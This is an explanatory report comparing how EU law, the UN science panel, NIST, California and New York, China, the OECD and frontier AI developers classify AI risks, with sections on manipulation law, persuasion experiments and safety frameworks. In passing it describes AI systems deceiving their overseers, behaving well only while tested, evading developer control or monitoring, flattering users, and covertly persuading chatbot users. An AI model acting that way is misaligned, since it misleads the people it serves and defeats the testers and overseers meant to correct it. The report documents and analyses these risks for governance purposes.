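The EU has two sets of rules on manipulation. The Code of Practice applies to the most capable models, while Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI systems, however capable the underlying model is.

| Source of the manipulation | International AI Safety Report | EU Code of Practice | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses AI to manipulate others | Malicious use | Harmful manipulation, if the targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Banned if it distorts decisions and significant harm is likely |
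| A product manipulates without anyone intending it | Mainly human autonomy, a systemic risk | No clear place; possibly a risk to public mental health | Can be banned without intent, but not if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took precautions |
| An AI system deceives its overseers | Loss of control, a malfunction | Loss of control | May be banned if significant harm is reasonably likely |

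In the Code, Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. They are particularly concerned about long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. They restrict the category to manipulation that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, but don't specify how large a population must be. This restriction excludes most individual fraud, including the case of a woman who lost €830,000 in a Brad Pitt impersonation scam.

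Companion apps may reach tens of millions of people, but they fit the definition poorly because "strategic" and "targeting" suggest that someone is pursuing an aim. A signatory could still identify the danger through the Code's general process, which mentions public mental health as an example.

Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025. The European Commission divides it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

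- Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

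The original proposal covered only *subliminal* techniques, such as images that flash past too quickly to notice. Amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban can now apply even when people know something is trying to influence them but can't resist it. That makes it broader than Bengio and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which requires some lack of awareness or understanding. It is also narrower, because manipulation without significant harm remains legal under this article.

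The ban doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that encourages users to exercise excessively without rest or water. If some users could be expected to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, the ban could apply even though the provider meant to improve their health. The ban also covers systems that learned to manipulate from their training data or by exploiting human feedback, which is how sycophancy can arise.

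The ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken suitable precautions. It may be impossible to tell whether a chatbot learned to flatter people because flattery worked or as a side effect of learning to be polite. In such cases, whether the ban applies may depend mostly on what the provider did to prevent harm.

Ordinary hallucinations may also fall outside the ban, especially if the provider has warned users about them and the system isn't meant for sensitive settings such as health or elections. But the Commission's examples of deception include a system that behaves well only while someone is testing it. Such a system could meet the third condition, because the testers might approve it when they would otherwise have stopped it.

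Political manipulation is harder to bring under the ban. The main types of harm the Commission names are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and broader harm to society may compound them. A voter misled by a chatbot may suffer none of the four. Large-scale election manipulation could therefore be a systemic risk under the Code without clearly being a prohibited practice.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so severe, the European Commission wants the prohibitions interpreted narrowly. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

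### How persuasive AI is in experiments

The best evidence on what makes AI persuasive comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 76,977 British adults, 707 political issues and 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

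On average, opinion moved 9.4 points more after the conversations than in the control group. Bengio and colleagues give the effect as about 12 points, close to the 11.76 points that one version of GPT-4o achieved.

The study's most quoted figures are relative gains, which are easy to misread as percentage points. Prompting raised persuasiveness by up to 27%, and *post-training*, the further training that follows a model's initial training, raised it by up to 51%. The 27% gain was an increase from 8.34 to 10.60 points, so reading it as 27 percentage points overstates it about twelvefold.

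| Change | Effect on persuasiveness |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.34 to 10.60 points (up 27%) |
| Having a specially trained version of GPT-4o pick, from a small Llama model's draft replies, the one it predicts will persuade most | About 6 to about 9 points (up by roughly half) |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | Up 1.8 points for models with identical post-training; 1.6 points across all models |
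| Giving the model information about the person | Up 0.4 points |

The result for computing power may not hold for commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. The result for the small Llama model suggests that people with little money could also build a persuasive system, and that a provider's safeguards might not stop them.

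Models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Personal details added little, and techniques such as moral reframing did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. More claims often meant lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Yet telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making more claims.

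People have difficulty matching this volume of information. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, 1,242 people answered trivia questions with money at stake. Their beliefs about the right answer moved by 17 percentage points after they talked to an AI system and by 9 after talking to another person. Most such studies compared AI systems with ordinary volunteers, who may not be skilled persuaders.

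Hackenburg and colleagues therefore recruited experts for their 2026 study, which covered 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching from a tool built around the same AI did not close the gap.

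The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Without that limit, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or one every 23 seconds in a typical 14-minute conversation, which is too fast for most people to check. Inaccurate claims hardly affected whether participants thought their partner had lied. This complicates the definition of manipulation, because the participants could see the arguments but could not judge them.

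AI also did better than professional fundraisers at raising money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

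Changing people's opinions may also not change their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) for the finding that AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated. Conversations with a lot of information changed opinions most but were less effective at getting people to act.

### Why effects shrink in ordinary use

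Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk, and the researchers chose the subject. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect weaker effects outside the laboratory. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, so cheap text removes only part of the expense. People have more to lose from changing their minds about something that affects their lives. They also hear competing messages, which can limit the influence of any one source.

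In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment on what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people during everyday use. The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided the voters into three groups for another eight weeks.

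One group used an unmodified chatbot. A second used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden arguments would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

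The hidden approach comes closer to manipulation as Bengio and colleagues define it, because users didn't know about the chatbot's instructions. But the open conversation, which most people would call persuasion, had about ten times the effect, so a large effect is a poor sign of manipulation.

The hidden message about basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. This was even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and topic suggestions partway through to create more openings for it.

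Low exposure explains only part of the difference. The secret instructions raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. If those people had been persuaded as much as people in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations, but it was less than a fifth of that. A passing mention was probably much weaker than a full discussion. Sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation under the secret instructions, compared with 212 in the open condition. The effect may also have faded before the final survey.

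Secrecy also had a drawback for the chatbot's operator. Users in the treated group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people but also lose more users.

The experiment may understate what a determined company could do. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train the model itself to persuade. Their participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. But the experiment may also overstate a company's influence, because the researchers paid people to use the chatbot regularly and chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views. Even a small shift could decide a close election if it affected enough voters.

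### What a persuasion score leaves out

A persuasion score measures how far a model moves people who are already discussing the chosen subject with it. The harm from manipulation also depends on how many people the model reaches, who they are, how long the effect lasts and what they do as a result. A model that moves opinion by 10 points but reaches only 1% of voters shifts the average by 0.1 points, while one that moves opinion by 2 points and reaches 50% of voters shifts it by 1 point.

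The Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to write scenarios describing how each systemic risk might materialise, in addition to scoring it. In March 2026 an EU taskforce discussed building the manipulation scenarios by context of exposure, starting from the situation in which people encounter the AI's influence. The table applies that idea to five situations.

| Context of exposure | Relevant evidence | What a score leaves open |
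|---|---|---|
| A user asks a chatbot how to vote | About 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 | How many people ask, and whether the answers favour one side |
| A chatbot slips arguments into other conversations | A shift of 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks | How often the subject comes up, and whether users notice |
| A campaign exchanges messages with voters | AI outperformed human experts in long conversations | How many voters reply and keep talking |
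| A companion app talks to someone for months | Small, mixed studies | Dependence, and the effect of trust built over time |
| An official uses AI to prepare a major decision | No direct test in these experiments | Whether one misleading answer is enough |

The average effect across a population is least informative about individual officials. A model might have little effect on a sample of thousands and still mislead a finance minister who is short of time. Almost no one in the population would be exposed, but the Code covers high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations because a single decision can affect so many people.

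The context also affects which safeguards could work. Labelling text as AI-generated is of limited use, since research has not found that it makes the text less persuasive. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, because covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot says. An auditor could put the same political questions to a chatbot every week and check whether the answers began to favour one side. Companion apps would be much harder to audit this way, because their influence may build up over months of private conversation. Bengio and colleagues note that outside researchers have little access to such conversations.

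## How do the United Nations, the United States and China divide the same risks?

A UN panel of scientists groups AI's effects by area of social life. In the United States, a federal standards agency lists 12 risks for organisations to manage, and two states define catastrophic risk by casualties and cost. China groups risks by whether they come from the technology, its use or its wider effects on society.

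### The UN panel: areas of social life

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of governments, and their job is to inform policy without prescribing it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 presents its findings under seven headings, which cover:

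- the state of AI science and where it is heading
- uses of AI in society, such as medicine, teaching, farming and research
- effects on the economy
- security, wider systems and the environment
- democracy, human rights and the information people receive
- culture, personal flourishing and autonomy, and the safety of children
- the reliability of AI, and ways to manage and govern it

The panel reviews opportunities as well as risks, so the material on societal applications is mostly about benefits, such as earlier screening for disease.

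The panel does not group risks by cause, so misuse falls under several headings. Cyberattacks come under security, deepfakes of politicians under democracy, and AI-generated sexual images of children mainly under child safety. The panel has no separate findings on fraud, but mentions it in the executive summary as something novices might do with advanced AI, and in an example about scams that use mobile money in East Africa.

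The UN panel also spreads malfunctions across several topics. It covers loss of control under security, fluent falsehoods from language models under AI science, and translation errors under culture. In Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Bengio and colleagues would call that a reliability failure, which is accurate but doesn't identify who is likely to suffer from it. The panel's arrangement makes it easier to see that a model can be fairly safe in English but dangerous in Tigrinya.

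Manipulation also falls under several headings. The panel puts political persuasion under democracy, companion apps that foster dependence under individual flourishing, and AI systems that deceive their evaluators under security.

The panel uses the term "systemic risk" without defining it. It applies the term both to sycophancy, which it links to severe mental health incidents and deaths, and to collusion or conflict between AI agents. These risks have little in common, because sycophancy can harm one person in a private conversation, whereas collusion requires at least two agents.

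Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes that the panel published its report only a few months after its first meeting. That may explain some of the unevenness. The panel does not claim to cover every risk.

### Should rules target content or systems?

On persuasion, the panel argues that the most urgent change in governance is to move from moderating content to regulating the systems that produce and spread it. Content moderation means deciding whether a particular post or video may stay online. Regulating the system would mean examining how a platform chooses what people see, or what a developer trained a chatbot to maximise.

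One reason is that some harms don't depend on any single message. The panel describes *synthetic consensus*, in which someone uses AI to produce content in bulk that simulates broad public agreement. Suppose 10,000 posts from fake residents support a new airport. A moderator who checks them one by one may find nothing false or illegal except the writer's identity. The *liar's dividend* is even harder to moderate because there is no fake content to remove. Once people know that deepfakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

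Developers can also make a model more persuasive through post-training and prompting, as the panel notes, citing measurements by Hackenburg and colleagues. The panel adds that reviewers rated 15–40% of the claims from models optimised for persuasion as likely misinformation, and that false claims persuaded people as well as true ones did. If so, filtering out every false claim would make the conversations more accurate but perhaps not much less persuasive.

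Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election over digital interference. According to the panel, a platform had reportedly shown test accounts content supporting one candidate several times more often than content supporting a rival. The platform disputed this, and the legal arguments continue. The complaint was about amplification, so judging each video separately would not have settled it.

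The evidence shows more clearly what rules should target than how urgent they are. The panel lists the path from individual conversations to effects on society as poorly understood. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot barely changed users' views. The experiment did not test social media feeds or a model trained to persuade, so it doesn't refute the panel, but it is a reason to be cautious about laboratory results.

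Regulating systems of influence also gives governments a say in how those systems work, which they could use to promote their own views. The panel cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter control of the media. Requiring platforms to disclose how they rank content would carry less of this danger than telling them what to rank highly. The EU's Digital Services Act is already a step in this direction, as it requires very large platforms to assess the risks they create.

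### NIST: a checklist of 12 risks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes voluntary guidance for organisations that develop or use AI. Its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A companion volume, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known as the Generative AI Profile, applies these functions to AI that produces text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks that such AI creates or makes worse.

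A footnote suggests malfunction, misuse and systemic risk as one way to group the risks, based partly on the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report.

| NIST's risk | What it covers | Suggested category |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | False content that a model states with confidence | Malfunction |
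| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice to commit crimes or self-harm | Malfunction |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unwanted inferences about people | All three |
| Environmental impacts | Heavy use of computing resources and its effects on ecosystems | Systemic |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance and overly uniform output | Malfunction |
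| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, unjustified distrust and emotional entanglement | Misuse |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content, including disinformation campaigns | Misuse |
| Information security | AI-aided hacking and attacks on AI systems | Misuse |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying and exposure of trade secrets | Systemic |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent | Misuse |
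| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from poorly vetted suppliers | Malfunction |

NIST defines "misuse" more broadly than the International AI Safety Report does. NIST's footnote puts over-reliance under "misuse by humans", which covers a doctor who trusts an incorrect AI summary without meaning to hurt anyone. Elsewhere NIST explains that harmful human behaviour may be "adversarial or not". The International AI Safety Report limits misuse to deliberate harmful use and discusses over-reliance under human autonomy, a systemic risk. If two organisations each used a different one of these definitions, adding up their "misuse" incidents would give a meaningless total.

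Overlap matters less in a checklist than in a statistical classification. Privacy can appear in all three categories because a model may leak personal data, a stalker may use a model to work out where someone lives, and developers may collect data from whole populations. NIST follows its list with suggested actions for each risk, so a manager needs to find the problem at least once, and a repeated entry does little harm.

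NIST also says it can be hard to decide whether bias is a harm. A speech recognition tool may work better for one dialect than another and still leave speakers of both better off than without it. To avoid disputes over the right comparison, NIST highlights cases in which AI leaves someone worse off than they would have been without it. This test resembles the idea of uplift, but it can miss discrimination. If a company's human recruiters were already biased against women, an equally biased hiring tool would leave a rejected woman no worse off by this measure, even though the company had discriminated against her.

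Loss of control is missing from the list. NIST limited the Profile to risks with empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. It did not apply this test very strictly, since it included CBRN weapons even though it reported that, in then-recent studies, language models had given minimal help beyond that of a search engine. Those studies are now old, and later trials have had mixed results.

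Job loss is also missing from the 12 entries, although NIST mentions labour markets as an example of effects beyond a single organisation. Another of its examples is *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many employers or lenders rely on the same algorithm and can therefore fail together. This is close to what financial regulators mean by systemic risk, but it isn't on the list either. Both were probably left off this management checklist because a single company can do little about the national labour market or its competitors' choice of software.

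In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework behind the Profile. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. According to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term the US administration wants to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The draft keeps the four functions and their 72 subcategories and covers generative AI and agents more fully. The public can comment until 8 February 2027.

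gHale mentions no replacement for the Generative AI Profile. The White House instruction was about the main framework, but if NIST applied it to the Profile as well, three of the 12 entries would be especially exposed: information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias. Deleting an entry would not change an employer's liability under discrimination law.

### California and New York: 50 people or $1 billion

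California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The model must also do at least one of these things:

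- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under California's SB 53, whether a risk is catastrophic depends on both the size of the possible disaster and the model's behaviour. For example, a model that evades its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if the consequences could also be large enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the casualty threshold and the three kinds of behaviour as four parallel items, which could suggest that any one of them is enough.

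California's legislators wrote that they were concerned about "malicious uses and malfunctions". They did not include systemic risk in the International AI Safety Report's sense. Their definition would not cover a model that contributed to a million redundancies or one that changed an election result by persuading voters.

The phrase "single incident" excludes most fraud. The woman who thought she was in touch with Brad Pitt lost €830,000. About 1,200 frauds of that size would cost €1 billion, but if different criminals committed them, they would be separate incidents. If one AI system ran all of them unsupervised, a lawyer might argue that they were a single incident, since the law doesn't define the phrase.

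The condition about human oversight could also have the strange effect of excluding attacks because the hackers supervise them. In the hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude did most of the work and people stepped in at critical decision points. If a similar campaign caused $2 billion in losses, that supervision might keep it outside the clause on cyberattacks, even though the clause would cover the same attack if the AI carried it out alone. The clause on weapons has no such condition, so it covers a terrorist who directs every step.

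California's SB 53 makes an exception for information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, adaptable model such as those behind chatbots). A developer can point to a textbook that contains the same information, but not to a competitor's chatbot. This avoids the shifting baseline that comes from measuring marginal risk against rival AI models.

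The thresholds determine what large developers must assess and disclose, and the state can impose civil penalties on those that break the rules. They do not by themselves make a developer liable for a disaster. Developers must also report *critical safety incidents* within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Some of these incidents involve no injury. For example, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

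The legislature originally passed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with a different definition, that of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum called the act's liability standard narrower than California's because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

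Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 aligned the act with California's law, including the term "catastrophic risk" and the thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce it.

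New York and California still differ in their wording on loss of control. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that evading control counts in New York only if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Read literally, this defines catastrophic risk in terms of itself. The legislators presumably wanted to exclude trivial cases, such as an agent that ignores an instruction to stop reformatting a document. California also excludes those cases, because they could not plausibly injure 50 people, so the practical difference may be small.

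### China: the technology, its use and its effects

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (September 2025) comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. It is guidance, not a law, and sorts risks into three groups.

*Inherent* risks come from flaws in the technology itself, such as biased algorithms, poisoned training data and insecure systems. *Application* risks arise when people use AI, for example to commit crimes, attack computer networks or obtain knowledge about weapons. *Derivative* risks are the wider consequences for society, such as lost jobs and pressure on resources.

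These groups resemble malfunction, misuse and systemic risk, but they are based on stages, from the technology's development to its effects on society, rather than on anyone's intent. Bias can therefore appear twice, first as a defect in an algorithm and later as greater discrimination in society.

The framework reflects its origin in cybersecurity. It names missiles alongside nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and treats influence on public opinion partly as "cognitive warfare", a hostile campaign against a population's beliefs. The UN panel describes much of this influence as a threat to human rights and democracy. The two descriptions can lead to different policies. A government that sees persuasion as an attack may respond by controlling information, which the panel also warns about.

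### Six harms in seven schemes

The OECD's definitions of incident and hazard also sort the same events by whether harm has already happened. A deepfake fraudster's attempt to obtain a payment is a hazard if the bank blocks it and an incident if the money goes through. A model's ability to help with a weapon could be a hazard even if nobody has used that ability, because the OECD's definition covers circumstances as well as events. The same ability could count as a catastrophic risk in California if a single incident could do enough damage.

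The table compares how the schemes treat six harms. "Omitted" means a scheme has no category for the harm. California and New York share a column because their definitions are now very similar.

| Harm | UN panel | NIST Profile | California and New York | China's Framework 2.0 | OECD | International AI Safety Report (2026) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake fraud | No findings of its own; named in the summary | Information integrity | Omitted, unless AI acts unsupervised and one incident passes the threshold | Application | Incident once the victim loses money | Malicious use | Usually omitted from the four specified risks |
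| AI-aided cyberattack | Security | Information security | Covered if AI acts unsupervised and one incident could pass the threshold | Application | Incident if it does harm; hazard if it plausibly could | Malicious use | Cyber offence |
| Biological weapon assistance | Security; also listed as an evidence gap | CBRN information or capabilities | Covered if the help is expert-level and one incident could pass the threshold | Application | Hazard until someone is harmed | Malicious use | CBRN |
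| Mass political persuasion | Human rights, information and democracy | Information integrity, if the content is false or misleading | Omitted | Application | Incident if it violates rights or harms communities | Malicious use | Harmful manipulation |
| Job loss | Economic implications | Omitted from the 12 risks | Omitted | Derivative | Unclear; possibly economic harm | Systemic risk | Omitted from the four specified risks |
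| Biased decisions | Human rights, security and culture | Harmful bias or homogenization | Omitted | Inherent and derivative | Incident if it violates rights | No separate section | Omitted from the four specified risks |

The EU Code only partly omits job loss, discrimination and large-scale fraud, because signatories can still identify them as systemic risks through its general process. NIST's treatment of persuasion has a less obvious gap. A campaign that changed millions of votes with accurate but carefully selected facts might not fit under its information integrity category, although it could count as harmful manipulation under the Code.

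The entry for job loss under the OECD's definitions is also uncertain because employers don't always give the real reason for redundancies, which can make it hard to tell whether AI led to them. The UN panel warns of "AI washing" (false or exaggerated claims about AI), particularly in the current wave of layoffs that companies attribute to AI.

### Why the divisions differ

The documents differ largely because they serve different purposes. The UN panel reviews the science for governments with very different problems. It can include a harm without deciding who is responsible or whether anyone must act, so broad and overlapping headings cause few problems. They also leave room for uncertainty. The panel reports in the same passage that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons and that the extent of the danger is poorly understood.

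A law that imposes duties and penalties can't be so open-ended. Before releasing a model, a developer covered by California's SB 53 needs to know which risks it must assess. Thresholds such as 50 people and $1 billion help, although predicting whether a future disaster would exceed them still takes considerable judgement. Discrimination and job loss fit such thresholds poorly because the harm builds up across thousands of small cases and is harder to trace to one model. Other laws can deal with these harms, so leaving them out of SB 53 does not permit Californian employers to discriminate.

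NIST writes for organisations that want to know what to do about AI risks, so its categories resemble the work of existing departments. For example, a security team can take charge of information security, and lawyers can handle intellectual property. The OECD wants countries to be able to compare reports of events, and distinguishing actual from possible harm is more useful for that than sorting risks by department. China's framework treats AI as part of national cybersecurity, so it emphasises foreign influence and weapons, but it also covers defects that engineers can fix.

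Biological weapons and job loss show how strongly a scheme's purpose can affect which risks it includes. Every scheme covers help with biological weapons, even though there is no firm evidence yet of how much AI adds to the danger outside the laboratory. One successful attack could be catastrophic, and a developer can take specific precautions against it. Job loss could affect far more people, but it is absent from NIST's checklist and the American state laws because no single developer or employer controls it.

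Some omissions result from political decisions rather than from differences in purpose. The White House instructed NIST to remove misinformation and climate change from its framework, although neither had become less relevant to risk managers. The General Assembly restricted the UN panel to non-military matters, so the panel can study how a chatbot might help a terrorist make a biological weapon, but not how it might help an army.

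## How do AI developers turn categories into tests and thresholds?

To help decide whether a particular model is safe to release, the largest AI developers turn risk categories such as cyber offence into tests. They publish *frontier safety frameworks*, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks began as voluntary policies, but the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 now call for them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a second document to satisfy regulators.

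### From a category to a decision

A developer first names a risk, such as cyber offence, then writes a scenario in which the harm comes about. For example, a small gang might want to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom. It must find an unrepaired weakness, write an exploit and move through the network unnoticed. If the gang lacks these skills and a model could supply them, the developer tests the model for them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the term *critical capability level* for the minimum set of capabilities with which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards.

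Next, developers need to set a threshold for the test. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a hypothetical developer, sets one for cyberattacks. A model reaches the threshold if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Testers have to give the model good tools and enough computing power, because attackers will. Testers may still miss some capabilities, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

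Models also improve between tests. Google therefore sets *alert thresholds*, the points at which a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR found in 2026 for mostly software tasks. In six months, that length would grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. A developer that tests twice a year against the eight-hour mark would need an alert threshold of about two and a half hours.

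A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards. In METR's template, the developer must protect the model's weights against most malicious attackers before developing such a model. Before releasing it, the developer must arrange to verify the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities. A developer can also restrict access to the whole model, as Google did at first with Gemini 4 Argon, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

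Finally, someone judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For a model at a critical level, Google requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. Reviewers can consider how well the safeguards resist attack, how many people will have access and what people can already do with competitors' models. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

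### What happened when a model crossed the line

OpenAI went through these steps in public with its model Astra. In early August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had, making Astra the first OpenAI model at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

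OpenAI had defined the threshold well before it decided what to do when a model crossed it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, noted that the company had not yet said how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising the framework as Astra neared the threshold, and that its new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage: isolating a model during research, monitoring it closely while staff use it, and protecting against misuse after release.

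Astra may also have reached the highest cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published for regulators in May 2026. That tier describes nearly the same abilities. METR's template, which draws on the EU Code, calls for at least one tier beyond what a developer's models can already do. If Astra has reached the third tier, OpenAI would need a fourth to follow the template.

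### What the three companies track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) appears to remain in force until the company finishes revising it. Google DeepMind uses version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect in July. The table also covers the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for regulators.

| Risk | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
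|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Critical level and a lower "tracked" level | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons |
| Cyber offence | Tracked | Critical level | Regulatory document only |
| Harmful manipulation | Regulatory document only, without tiers | Exploratory critical level | Regulatory document only |
| Loss of control | Regulatory document; tiers mostly exploratory | Tracked level for stealth and awareness of its situation | Threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings |
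| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Two critical levels | Threshold |

A company may still act on a risk where the table shows a gap. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold, yet the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Google includes nuclear weapons in its critical level for CBRN weapons, while OpenAI concentrates on biological and chemical threats, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

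The companies also choose different baselines for measuring uplift. Google compares a model with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's tier for helping novices make weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of one. Fixed baselines keep each new model from looking harmless merely because it is compared with the last one.

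Competitors' models can still affect the final decision, however. Google may accept a risk partly because an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already public. Anthropic also allows such arguments, but if one plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. (The trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.)

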